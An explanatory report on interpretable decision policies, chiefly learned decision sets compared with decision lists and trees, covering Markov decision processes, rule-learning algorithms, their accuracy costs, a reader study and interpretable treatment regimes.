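# Interpretable Sequential Decision Policies: What Learned Decision Sets Offer and What They Cost in Accuracy

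## Sequential decisions, policies and readable rules

A sequential decision policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation a decision-maker may meet, in problems where each action changes the situations that follow. Examples include a plan for adjusting a patient's drug dose each week and a program that controls a set of traffic lights. Computers now learn many such policies, often as neural networks, which compute each action through a long chain of arithmetic using thousands or more learned numbers. Some researchers instead restrict the policy to a form that people can follow. This report focuses mainly on decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules, each of which a person can read without the others. Two closely related forms are decision lists, which chain their rules with "else if", and decision trees, in which a branching series of tests leads to an action.

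### Acting over time

The usual model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which grew out of operations research in the 1950s. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a numerical reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. At each step, the decision-maker, or agent, observes the state, chooses an action, receives the reward and moves to a new state.

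A policy, with the symbol π, assigns an action π(s) to each state s. It can also be random and assign probabilities to actions, but Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, call the interpretation of random policies an open problem, and readable policies here are deterministic unless the text notes otherwise. The quality of a policy is its return, the sum of the rewards it earns over time, with later rewards discounted:

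$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,\pi(s_t))\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step t, R is the reward, and 𝔼 is the average over the random starting state and the random outcomes of the agent's actions. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy has the highest return of any policy, and an MDP may have several optimal policies.

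### A grid of four cells

Kohler and colleagues use an example small enough to solve in one's head. A square contains four cells, with x running from 0 to 2 across and y from 0 to 2 upwards. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Once it reaches the goal, the bottom-right cell, it stays there and earns a reward for every action. Actions elsewhere earn nothing. We assume that the reward is 1, that γ is 0.99, and that a move into an outer wall leaves the agent where it is.

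The optimal policy follows by working backwards. In the goal the agent earns 1 now and faces the same prospects one step later, so the value V of being there satisfies V = 1 + 0.99V, which gives 100. A cell next to the goal is one step away and is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99. The top-left cell is two steps away and is worth 98.01. The general form of this reasoning is the Bellman equation,

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

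in which P is the probability of reaching the next state s′. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, starts from a guess and applies the equation again and again until the values settle. One optimal policy for the grid is this:

| Cell | x | y | Action | Return from this cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 | 1.5 | right | 98.01 |
| Top right | 1.5 | 1.5 | down | 99 |
| Bottom left | 0.5 | 0.5 | right | 99 |
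| Bottom right (goal) | 1.5 | 0.5 | down | 100 |

### One policy, four forms

The table is itself a complete policy, and with four rows anyone can read it. Tables stop being readable as states multiply. Noughts and crosses against a random opponent, one of thirteen test problems that Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, set up, already has 2,424 states. The other forms save space by grouping states that share an action:

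- As a tree: test whether x is at most 1. On the "yes" branch go right, on the "no" branch go down. The depth, meaning the largest number of tests on any path, is 1.
- As a list: if x is at most 1, go right; else go down.
- As a decision set: if x is at most 1, go right. If x is above 1, go down.

These look nearly the same because the problem is so small, but adding a third action shows the difference. Suppose the policy goes left in the goal cell, which doesn't affect the outcome, since the agent stays there anyway. The list becomes "if x is at most 1, go right; else if y is above 1, go down; else go left". The last line has no conditions of its own, so a reader has to remember that both earlier conditions were false to see that it applies to the bottom-right cell. The same line in the decision set, "if x is above 1 and y is at most 1, go left", is longer but makes sense on its own.

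Overlapping rules complicate that independence. If the set also contained the shorter rule "if y is above 1, go down", two rules would apply in the top-left cell, one for right and one for down. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) defines the form for classification, where each rule ends in a label instead of an action. When exactly one rule applies, it supplies the label. When none applies, a default label is used, and when several apply, a tie-breaking function picks among them. The paper's learning method favours short rules with little overlap, because a reader who meets an overlap needs the tie-breaking function as well as the rules.

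Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that trees, lists and decision sets can all express the same policies, though one form may need many more rules than another. To convert a tree into a decision set, each path from the first test to an action is written as one rule. A tree of depth 3 yields at most eight rules with at most three conditions each, and no two of them overlap. The best decision set within these limits therefore performs at least as well as the best tree of depth 3.

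This matters because more of the research uses trees than rules. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 27 works that represent a policy as a decision tree and 14 that use rules of any kind. (Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, guided by reward.) Good results for small trees therefore also show what decision sets can achieve, but they don't show whether an algorithm that searches for decision sets would find rules as good, or whether people would find those rules as easy to read.

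### Why a trained network is hard to read

An Atari-playing network in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) takes the 128 bytes of the game console's memory as input and has two layers of 64 units, followed by 18 outputs, one for each action. It is small by current standards, with 13,586 parameters, but working out one action still takes 13,440 multiplications. A person who needed ten seconds for each would spend about 37 hours on a single move and still not know the reason for it.

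Size is only part of what makes a network hard to read. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied networks of 20,486 weights that play a miniature version of Breakout, the bat-and-ball game. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, had written the weights of one network directly, and only 815 of them were nonzero. Two AI models, working separately, translated that network back into ordinary program code that chose the same action in all 49,189 game states tested. A trained network of the same shape uses nearly all of its weights, most of them tiny.

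Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three games of their own and gave Astra the weights. It recovered where things are on the board, which people can also see in a simple heatmap of the first layer, but it mostly missed how the games work. For Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game in each of three attempts, but it mistook the action that whacks a mole for one the player avoids. For a shooting game, it worked out that "up" and "down" fire shots in one of three attempts. Three attempts per game is thin evidence, but an experiment on image classifiers had similar results. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. The model correctly found that the outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. After Ahmed rearranged the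 order of the classes, it still found the groups, but every interpretation it gave of a pair of classes was wrong, apparently because it was relying on the familiar order of a well-known dataset. In both experiments, what the AI models recovered came mostly from the weights attached directly to the inputs or outputs, and neither model gave a dependable account of how a network gets from one to the other. Goworek and colleagues describe the exact functions of single components in a conventionally trained network as almost impossible to disentangle.

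### What makes a model readable

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) defines two properties that the grid rules have and the Atari network lacks. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part of it, including every input, has an intuitive explanation. The rule "if x is at most 1, go right" meets both definitions. A rule such as "if feature 17 is above 0.3, go right" is just as easy to carry out by hand, but it is not decomposable if nobody can explain feature 17. Lipton was writing about models that make single predictions and left reinforcement learning aside, but Vos and Verwer apply both terms to small trees that choose actions.

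A policy made of rules does not necessarily have either property. Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to compute one output. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,023 tests but uses only ten for any one decision, so a person could follow each decision without understanding the policy as a whole. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, observe that policies converted into tree rules often remain too complex for people to understand, and propose a way to cut them down.

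Sometimes a larger decision tree performs no better than a smaller one. In one of Vos and Verwer's problems, a robot crosses a space of 5 × 5 × 5 cells, each of which may make it disappear. A tree that copies the optimal policy exactly has 68 tests, but another tree achieves the same return with 7.

The size limit for a readable policy is partly a convention. Lipton calls "reasonable time" subjective. Vos and Verwer limit trees to depth 3 but concede that the precise limit is debatable, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also caps the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable. Here, a readable policy is one limited to a form chosen so that people can follow it, such as at most ten short rules. Any estimate of the accuracy lost to readability depends on that limit.

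### Two meanings of accuracy

A classifier's accuracy is the share of cases it gets right. A policy seldom has a set of correct answers to check against, so people who call a policy accurate may mean either that it agrees with an expert's actions or that it earns a high return. The grid shows how much these two measures can differ.

If the agent always starts in the top-left cell, an expert following the two rules goes right, then down, and never enters the bottom-left cell. Two policies can each agree with this expert in three of the four cells and still perform very differently. A policy that differs only by going up in the bottom-left cell receives the same reward as the expert, because it never reaches that cell. A policy that differs only by going left in the top-right cell moves back and forth between the two upper cells forever and receives no reward.

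Disagreement with the expert can also be harmless in a cell the agent crosses. Kohler and colleagues note that the grid has a second optimal tree of depth 1, which goes right if y is at most 1 and down otherwise. It reaches the goal by the other route, so it matches the expert in only two cells, but it earns the same reward.

| Policy | Cells where it agrees with the expert | Return from top left | Normalised return |
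|---|---|---|---|
| The two rules (the expert) | 4 of 4 | 98.01 | 1 |
| Goes up in the bottom-left cell | 3 of 4 | 98.01 | 1 |
| Goes left in the top-right cell | 3 of 4 | 0 | −16.6 |
| The second optimal tree | 2 of 4 | 98.01 | 1 |
| Picks every action at random | 1 of 4 on average | 92.45 | 0 |

Weighting each cell by how much time the expert spends in it corrects for the harmless error in the bottom-left cell, but it also makes the ruinous error look better. If time is discounted in the same way as reward, the expert spends 98% of its time in the goal and about 1% in the top-right cell. The policy that never reaches the goal would then agree with the expert 99% of the time.

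Whether the error is harmless also depends on where the agent starts. An agent that started in the bottom-left cell and went up would take the longer route and earn 97.03 instead of 99.

The last column of the table answers a different difficulty, which is that raw returns are hard to judge. Random wandering earns 92.45 here, because the agent soon stumbles into the goal and collects rewards from then on. That looks close to the best possible 98.01, although the policy contains no skill. Vos and Verwer therefore rescale returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the unrestricted optimal policy scores 1:

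$$\text{normalised return}=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\text{random})}{J(\text{optimal})-J(\text{random})}$$

Scores can fall below 0, as the third row shows. Vos and Verwer point out that even the best small tree can do worse than random choice, since it has few leaves and each leaf always gives the same action.

### The question

On the grid, two readable rules achieve as much return as any policy can. With only one rule for the whole grid, such as "always go right", an agent starting in the top-left cell ends up against a wall and receives no reward. Realistic problems have far more states, and it is seldom obvious in advance whether ten short rules are enough. The difference in return between the best policy of any kind and the best readable one is the price of interpretability. A readable policy may do badly in an experiment because of this unavoidable gap, or because the algorithm that produced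 it missed better rules of the same length.

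## Decision sets: how unordered rules are learned and read

The best-known method for learning decision sets comes from classification, in which a model labels each case and the label has no effect on which case comes next. Lakkaraju and colleagues published it in 2016, and other researchers have since rebuilt it, criticised it and proposed competitors. Their experiments measure how much accuracy a model loses when limited to short unordered rules, and one tests whether people understand such rules better than a decision list. None of the experiments involve sequences of decisions.

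### Rules, cover and overlap

A rule consists of one or more conditions joined by "and", plus a label. Its cover is the set of cases in the data that meet all its conditions, whatever their true labels. Two rules overlap on the cases that both cover.

Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate these ideas with seven rules for diagnosing patients. One assigns lung cancer to smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness. Another assigns diabetes to smokers aged 60 or over whose rescaled body mass index is at least 0.2. A 62-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and an index of 0.2 or more meets the conditions of both rules, which assign different diagnoses.

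The researchers broke such ties by using the rule with the highest F1 score on the training data. F1 combines precision (the share of covered patients who have the disease) with recall (the share of patients with the disease whom the rule covers). The default label was the most common class, but in fraud detection, for example, where missing a rare case is costly, it could be the rarest class.

Across the three datasets, the default or the tie-break determined the label in 14% to 22% of cases. In those cases, a reader can't work out the label from one rule alone.

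### The unwritten conditions in a decision list

The same paper prints a decision list learned from the same medical data:

1. If respiratory illness, smoker and age at least 50, then lung cancer.
2. Else if at risk of depression, then depression.
3. Else if body mass index at least 0.2 and age at least 60, then diabetes.
4. Else if headaches and dizziness, then depression.
5. Else if doctor visits at least 0.3, then diabetes.
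6. Else if disposition to tiredness, then depression.
7. Else diabetes.

The third line states two conditions but applies only to patients who don't match the first two lines. In full, it assigns diabetes to patients who are at least 60 and have an index of at least 0.2, provided they are not at risk of depression and do not combine a respiratory illness with smoking and an age of at least 50. The sixth line states one condition but depends on nine others. Each new line also covers a narrower group, so readers learn about a class near the bottom mainly from the conditions its patients do not meet.

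The list is still shorter as printed, with 10 conditions in total compared with 18 in the decision set next to it. But Lakkaraju and colleagues measure the length of a rule in a list by also counting the conditions above it. By that measure, rules average 6.7 conditions in the list and 2.6 in the set.

### Equal expressive power, unequal size

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT*, give an example of how equivalent lists and sets can differ in size, with eight cases, five yes-or-no features (A to E) and one class, H. These are a smallest list and a smallest set that label all eight cases correctly:

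| Decision list | Decision set |
|---|---|
| If A, then H | If A, then H |
| Else if B, then not H | If not A and B, then not H |
| Else if C, then H | If not B and C, then H |
| Else not H | If not A and not C, then not H |

If each condition and each label counts as one point, the list has size 7 and the set has size 11. The set is longer because its rules must include conditions that are implied by the order of the rules in the list.

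The difference grows with the number of rules. For example, a list might have 20 rules with one condition each and labels that alternate between two classes. In an equivalent decision set that spells out both classes and has no conflicts, each rule must also exclude every earlier rule with the opposite label, which raises the total from 20 conditions to 120. A set without conflicting rules gives the same labels when read as a list in any order, so the smallest list is never longer than the smallest such set.

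Trees can be much larger than either. Suppose ten rules each assign "yes" to cases that meet a pair of conditions, no two rules share a condition, and the default is "no". The decision set has 20 conditions, but an equivalent tree needs more than a thousand leaves, because each pair can fail in two ways and the tree has to repeat the remaining tests after each. So a problem may have a good short decision set even if it has no good small tree.

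### Seven terms in one score

The 2016 method has two stages. First, Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding frequent combinations, collects every combination of conditions that holds in at least 1% of the cases. Each combination paired with each label gives a candidate rule. A search then looks for the subset R of candidates with the highest weighted score:

$$f(R)=\sum_{i=1}^{7}\lambda_i f_i(R)$$

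In the table below, N is the number of cases, m is the number of combinations, and L is the number of conditions in the longest candidate.

| Term | Value | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | m − number of rules | Few rules |
| f₂ | L × m − total number of conditions | Short rules |
| f₃ | N × m² − overlap between rules with the same label | Little repetition |
| f₄ | N × m² − overlap between rules with different labels | Clear boundaries between classes |
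| f₅ | Number of classes with at least one rule | A description of every class, including rare ones |
| f₆ | N × m − cases covered wrongly, added up over the rules | Precision |
| f₇ | Number of cases that at least one rule covers correctly | Recall |

The large constants keep the terms from going negative, as the search method requires. Lakkaraju and colleagues set the weights λ by holding back 5% of the data and looking for the values that gave the most accurate decision set within fixed limits. The limits were at most 15 rules, an average of at most ten conditions per rule, at most 10% overlap, at most 15% of cases without a rule, and at least one rule for every class. Setting the weights by hand is harder. Filip and Kliegr (2019), who independently reimplemented the method as *PyIDS*, point out that the seven terms have different scales, so the weights do not correspond directly to how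 short or how separate the rules will be.

### Searching with a guarantee

With only 100 candidates there are already about 10³⁰ possible subsets, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. The score does have a helpful property, submodularity. A function of sets is submodular if adding an item to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

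$$f(A\cup\{r\})-f(A)\;\ge\;f(B\cup\{r\})-f(B)\qquad\text{whenever }A\subseteq B,\ r\notin B$$

Recall is the easiest term to check. A rule that correctly covers 100 patients adds 100 to f₇ if it is the first rule in the set, but only 40 if other rules already cover 60 of those patients. The overlap terms follow the same pattern, because a new rule has more rules to overlap with in a larger set. The number of rules, their lengths and their errors add up, so a rule changes f₁, f₂ and f₆ by the same amount in any set. A sum of submodular functions with non-negative weights is also submodular.

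An extra rule can lower the total score, so the standard guarantee for adding the best rule one at a time does not apply. Lakkaraju and colleagues use smooth local search instead, an algorithm from earlier work on submodular functions:

1. Start with an empty set A of preferred rules.
2. Draw random subsets of the candidates in which each rule in A appears with probability 2/3 and every other rule with probability 1/3. Use them to estimate how much each candidate raises the score on average.
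3. Add to A a rule that clearly raises the score. If there is none, remove from A a rule that clearly lowers it. Then estimate again.
4. When no rule qualifies, return one more random subset, drawn with the same probabilities.
5. Run the whole search a second time, but return all the candidates outside A. Keep whichever of the two results scores higher.

The expected score of the result is at least 2/5 of the best possible score, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of candidates grows.

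This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because constants make up most of the score. With 1,000 cases, 100 combinations and equal weights, an empty decision set, which gives every case the default label, scores more than 99.99% of the maximum. The weight on recall would have to be about 30,000 times the other weights before the empty set scored below 2/5 of the maximum. The random final step does not favour small decision sets either. With 300 candidates, step 4 returns at least 100 rules on average. The case for the method therefore depends on its experimental results.

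Filip and Kliegr could not rerun those experiments, because the datasets are not public. On a dataset of Titanic passengers, their code and the original code produced the same rules when both used a simpler, non-random search. Smooth local search could return quite different rules from one run to the next. In their 2016 paper, Lakkaraju and colleagues report using smooth local search to learn from hundreds of thousands of cases in a few minutes, but Filip and Kliegr found that public datasets of similar size needed too much computation for either version of the code, although theirs was much faster.

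### Accuracy on three datasets

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their method on records of 86,152 defendants released on bail, 21,713 school students and 150,743 patients. The models predicted whether a defendant would miss court or commit a violent or non-violent crime, whether a student would graduate on time, graduate late or drop out, and which of six diseases a patient had. They reported AUC (area under the ROC curve), which measures how well a model ranks cases. Random guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

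| Method | Bail | Students | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision sets (the 2016 method) | 69.78 | 75.12 | 61.19 |
| CN2, an older learner of unordered rules | 71.02 | 76.36 | 64.78 |
| Bayesian decision lists | 67.18 | 72.54 | 59.18 |
| CBA, which learns decision lists | 70.68 | 76.02 | 63.03 |
| Single decision tree | 70.08 | 75.31 | 63.28 |
| Random forest of 50 trees | 70.87 | 77.12 | 63.92 |
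| Gradient boosting with 50 trees | 71.23 | 77.18 | 64.21 |
| Logistic regression | 66.39 | 73.76 | 60.02 |

The paper's abstract describes decision sets as equal in accuracy to state-of-the-art methods. This is roughly right for the bail and student data, where the best rival, gradient boosting, leads by 1.5 and 2.1 points. On the medical data, the best rival is CN2, which leads by 3.6 points. The decision set's improvement over guessing there is about a quarter smaller than CN2's. Because CN2 also learns unordered rules, the rule form itself does not explain the gap.

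Most of the AUC gap comes from brevity. CN2 used 38 rules averaging 9.78 conditions, while the decision set used 12 rules averaging 3.17. When the researchers dropped the two conciseness terms, f₁ and f₂, the medical AUC rose from 61.19 to 63.64, closing about two-thirds of the gap. The average rule more than doubled in length, to 6.88 conditions, while the number of rules rose only to 14.

Dropping the two overlap terms raised the overlap score from 0.09 to 0.16 but left the AUC almost unchanged at 61.02. On these data, then, keeping rules short lowered the AUC by about 2.5 points, while keeping them apart did not measurably lower it. Removing f₅ left one rare blood cancer without any rule and lowered the AUC to 59.28. The paper reports these variations only for the medical data. These losses can't be converted into return, because a wrong label here never changes which patient comes next.

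### A test with readers

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether people understand the rules by recruiting 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either the medical decision set or a Bayesian decision list learned from the same data. The students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether a few given attributes of a patient were enough to be sure of a diagnosis. For two further questions, they described in writing all the patients to whom the model would assign a given disease.

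| Task | Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | Correct answers | 81% | 17% |
| | Average time | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| | Average length | 31 words | 121 words |
| True or false | Correct answers | 97% | 82% |
| | Average time | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

The times and lengths for written descriptions include only correct answers. Two evaluators marked each description, and the researchers excluded the roughly 11% on which the two disagreed. Students with the list often left out the conditions implied by earlier lines. Some described one class in terms of another, for example writing that a patient without lung cancer was likely to have depression.

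The gap in written descriptions is very large, but the task favors decision sets. To describe a class correctly from a decision list, a student has to write out every implied negation, and a decision set has none. The study did not ask students to label a fully described patient. To do that, a reader of a list can stop at the first matching rule, while a reader of a set has to check whether other rules also match.

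The comparison also covers only one set and one list from one dataset. The list had no rules for two of the six diseases, so the two differed in content as well as form. The participants already knew how "and", "or" and "else" work in logic, and doctors or judges might do better or worse with either form.

### When unordered rules conflict

A tie-breaking function can bring back the order that decision sets are supposed to avoid. Following the 2016 description, Filip and Kliegr label a new case by sorting the rules by F1 score and using the first one that matches, which makes the model a decision list whose order the reader may never see. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) makes the same criticism of most methods that claim to learn unordered rules. In *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024), each rule gives a probability for every class,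 and overlaps worsen the model's fit to the data unless the overlapping rules give similar probabilities. A reader who finds one matching rule can then rely on it without checking a ranking.

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, work out when a single rule is a sufficient explanation. If no rule with a different label can also apply, meeting the rule's conditions guarantees its label. Otherwise it may not, as with the 62-year-old smoker. They found that in rule sets from the software package Orange, which averaged 175 rules, about half of all pairs of rules with different labels could apply together. In sets from Boomer, a package that deliberately combines many rules to raise accuracy, 99% could. This test is stricter than the 2016 measure of overlap, which counts only cases in the data, because two rules that share no training case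 may still conflict on a new one.

The paths of a tree never overlap, but they often contain unnecessary conditions. Siala and colleagues completed their analysis for 175 classification trees from the widely used package scikit-learn. Every tree had conditions that a person could delete from a path without changing any label, because other paths to the same label already covered the extra cases. About a third of the conditions were redundant in this way. A decision set copied path by path from a tree may therefore be longer than necessary.

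Other methods also select rules from a pool of candidates but limit overlap differently. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) treats low overlap as diversity and selects rules greedily, with a guarantee of at least half the best possible score. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) sets a hard limit on overlap instead of a penalty. Its algorithm builds a graph that links any two candidates whose overlap exceeds a chosen rate, then uses the links to select a limited number of rules whose overlap stays within that rate.

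### Finding the smallest set exactly

For small problems, exact methods can show whether an approximate search has missed better rules. *A SAT Based Approach to Learn Explainable Decision Sets*, published in 2018, uses SAT solvers, programs that either find values that make a logical formula true or prove that none exist. Yu and colleagues report that this approach clearly outperformed the 2016 method.

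In their own version, Yu and colleagues represent a decision set as a row of N slots, each holding either a condition or the label that ends a rule. Logical constraints track which training cases match the conditions so far, forbid any case from reaching a wrong label, and require every case to reach the right one. The solver tries N = 1, then 2, and so on. In the example with features A to E, it proves that no set of size 1 to 10 works and then finds one of size 11, which must be the smallest.

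The 2018 approach minimised the number of rules first. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) was the first to directly minimise total size, the number of conditions and labels in the model, because a few very long rules can be harder to read than several short ones. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues, 2021) compared the two goals on problems that both methods could solve. The average total size was 116.2 when minimising the number of rules and 62.2 when minimising total size.

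Exact search is slow. The 2020 method solved 351 of 1,065 test problems within half an hour each. Ignatiev and colleagues solved 800 by splitting the task between two programs. The first lists rules that make no errors on the training data and have no unnecessary conditions, and the second picks the smallest collection of those rules that covers every case.

However, a decision set of minimum size can still contain conflicting rules. Ignatiev and colleagues give an example with four past invitations to a date. Two decision sets of equal size fit all four. In one, no invitation can match both a "yes" rule and a "no" rule. The other predicts "no" when there is a good television show and "yes" on warm weekends, so it gives both answers for a warm weekend with a good show.

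The exact methods also make the tradeoff between size and accuracy clearer. A perfect decision set labels every training case correctly, while a sparse one allows some errors so that it can use fewer conditions. On the problems that every method finished, *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* reports 85.89% accuracy on new cases for perfect sets and 67.42% for the sparsest ones, compared with 80.50% for RIPPER, a fast approximate rule learner. Across all 1,065 problems, with unfinished ones counted as zero, the sparsest sets averaged 60.91% and RIPPER 68.13%. The sparsest sets had an average size of 4.18, compared with 35.14 for RIPPER, but more than 400 of them contained no conditions and gave every case the same label.

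These figures count a case as wrong if any rule with a wrong label covers it, even when a correct rule also does. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) likewise treats a case as misclassified when two matching rules disagree. Under this scoring, CN2, the most accurate method on the 2016 medical data, came last with 43.73%. Methods that produce many overlapping rules may get much of their usual accuracy from the tie-break.

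Yu and colleagues also compared sets with lists by the amount of text needed to explain one label. For a list, the explanation includes every condition down to the line that applied. For a set, it is the rule that applied, a rule from each side if rules conflicted, or the whole set if none applied. The sizes again include labels, and the averages for sparse models cover the problems that each method solved.

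| | Perfect lists | Perfect sets | Sparse lists | Sparse sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the model | 9.9 | 20.6 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Average size of an explanation | 6.9 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

Perfect sets are twice as long as perfect lists, but their explanations are half as long, which fits the results with the Stanford students. Among sparse models, lists are shorter on both measures and about as accurate (69.9% against 67.6%). A likely reason is that such a short list has almost no earlier rules to keep in mind, while a case that matches no rule in a sparse set needs the whole set as its explanation. Unordered rules therefore have an advantage only when the model has enough rules to make their order hard to keep track of.

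## Rule sets that choose actions

Rule overlaps and defaults matter more in a policy than in a classifier, because one wrong action can change which situations the policy faces next.

### A corridor with reversed controls

Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, taught agents to walk along a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. The agent starts in cell 0 and chooses left or right at each step. It loses one point per step until it reaches cell 3 or has taken 50 steps. In cell 1 the controls work in reverse, so choosing left moves the agent right. An agent that knew its cell number learned these rules, which reach the goal in three steps for a return of −3:

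- If in cell 1, go left.
- If not in cell 1, go right.

The policy stays the same if we delete the second rule and make "right" the default action. The default then decides two of the three steps. If the default were "left", the agent would push against the wall in cell 0 until time ran out. It would never reach cell 1, so its only rule would never apply. The share of cases left to the default depends on the data in a classifier, but in a policy it also depends on which states the agent reaches by following the rules and the default.

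A conflict can be just as harmful. Suppose we add the rule "if there is no wall on either side, go right", which applies in cells 1 and 2. It is correct in cell 2 but conflicts with the first rule in cell 1. If a tie-break favours "right", the agent moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1 and finishes with −50. The tie-break in the 2016 method relies on correct labels, which are seldom available for a policy, so the policy's designer must settle conflicts another way or prevent them.

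### Treatment rules as decision lists

Medical statisticians call a policy for choosing treatments a treatment regime. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) describes regimes that adapt to a patient's changing condition, which matters most in chronic disease. Much of the work on readable rules covers the simpler problem of making one decision per patient. This is close to classification, except that the best treatment for each patient is unknown, because a medical record shows only how the patient did on the treatment they received.

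Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2015), in *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes*, learned this list from a trial with 647 chronically depressed patients:

1. If the somatic anxiety score is above 1 and the retardation score (slowed thought and speech) is above 2, give the drug nefazodone.
2. Else if the Hamilton anxiety score is above 23 and the sleep disturbance score is above 2, give psychotherapy.
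3. Else give both.

To choose between lists, they estimate the average outcome if every patient followed a given list π:

$$\hat R(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu(X_i,\pi(X_i))+\frac{\mathbb{1}\{A_i=\pi(X_i)\}}{\hat\omega(X_i,A_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i,A_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $X_i$ describes patient $i$, $A_i$ is the treatment the patient received and $Y_i$ is the outcome. The first term is a statistical model's prediction of the outcome under the recommended treatment. If the patient received that treatment, the second term corrects the prediction by its error, divided by the estimated chance $\hat\omega$ of receiving it. With two equally likely treatments, each error counts double to make up for the patients who received the other treatment. The estimate is "doubly robust", meaning that, given enough data, it is right if either the outcome model or the model of treatment chances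 is right.

The search builds a list one line at a time:

1. Try every condition on one or two variables, with every pair of treatments, and keep the one-line list with the best estimated outcome.
2. Write that list in two equivalent ways, with the condition or its opposite as the first line, because each version allows different second lines.
3. For each version, find the best next line while leaving the earlier lines fixed.
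4. Stop when the improvement is less than about 1.64 times its standard error, or after ten lines.
5. Among lists that achieve the same estimated outcome, choose the one that needs the fewest measurements on average.

Step 5 takes advantage of the order of the rules, since a patient who matches the first line of the depression list doesn't need the Hamilton or sleep scores. An unordered set doesn't specify which measurement the doctor should take first.

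Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations, in which they knew the best policy. Each simulated patient below had ten variables, and higher scores are better.

| Best possible policy | Decision list | Linear regression | Flexible regression | Variables the list needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short list | 2.78 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 1.6 |
| Weighted sum of two variables | 2.70 | 2.80 | 2.79 | 1.6 |
| Weighted sum of four variables | 2.89 | 3.37 | 3.35 | 2.5 |
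| Nonlinear, three treatments | 3.98 | 3.46 | 3.95 | 1.6 |

The list does best in the first and last rows and much worse in the third, because a few thresholds on one or two variables approximate a sum of four variables poorly. In the third row, random treatment would score 2.00 and the best possible policy 3.37, so the list achieves about 65% of the possible improvement.

On the depression data, the list led to an estimated symptom score of 12.9, compared with 11.8 for a regression policy that used 24 variables (lower is better). The size of this loss is hard to judge without the score for giving everyone both treatments, the most effective single option in the trial. On data from 1,164 breast cancer patients, estimated three-year disease-free survival was almost equal, at 65% with a list and 66% with a regression policy.

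### Rules that count the cost of tests

Lakkaraju and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes Using Markov Decision Processes*, include costs in the score itself. Their method looks for the list with the highest value of

$$\lambda_1\,(\text{average outcome})-\lambda_2\,(\text{average cost of tests})-\lambda_3\,(\text{average cost of treatment}).$$

They used records of bail decisions and of 60,048 asthma patients. For bail, an outcome scored 100 if the defendant caused no problems, 66 for missing court, 33 for a non-violent crime and 0 for a violent one. Looking up someone's age cost 1 and a drug test cost 6. Release without conditions cost 20, and release with conditions cost 40. The method produced this list:

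1. If female, with a minor charge and no previous offence, release without conditions.
2. Else if there is a previous offence and a prior arrest, release with conditions.
3. Else if the charge is a misdemeanour and age is at most 30, release with conditions.
4. Else if age is at least 50 and there is no prior arrest, release without conditions.
5. Else if single, not paying rent and charged with a misdemeanour, release with conditions.
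6. Else if there are at least five recent addresses, release with conditions.
7. Else release without conditions.

The list never uses the most expensive information, mental illness and drug tests. Only 21% of defendants reach the rules that use information about their personal lives. Likewise, an expensive breathing test appears only in the last rule of the asthma list, so only 8% of patients need it.

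The MDP in the paper's title describes how the rule list is built, not what happens to a defendant or patient over time. Each person receives only one decision. The states are partly written lists, and each action either adds a rule or finishes the list with a default. The reward is the resulting change in the list's score. A tree search explores these choices 50,000 times. It skips any partial list that could not lead to the best score even if everyone without an assigned treatment got their best one at no further cost.

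| Method | Bail: outcome | Bail: test cost | Asthma: outcome | Asthma: test cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and Rudin's lists | 79.2 | 8.9 | 74.4 | 13.9 |
| The same method, counting outcomes only | 81.7 | 14.0 | 79.4 | 18.3 |
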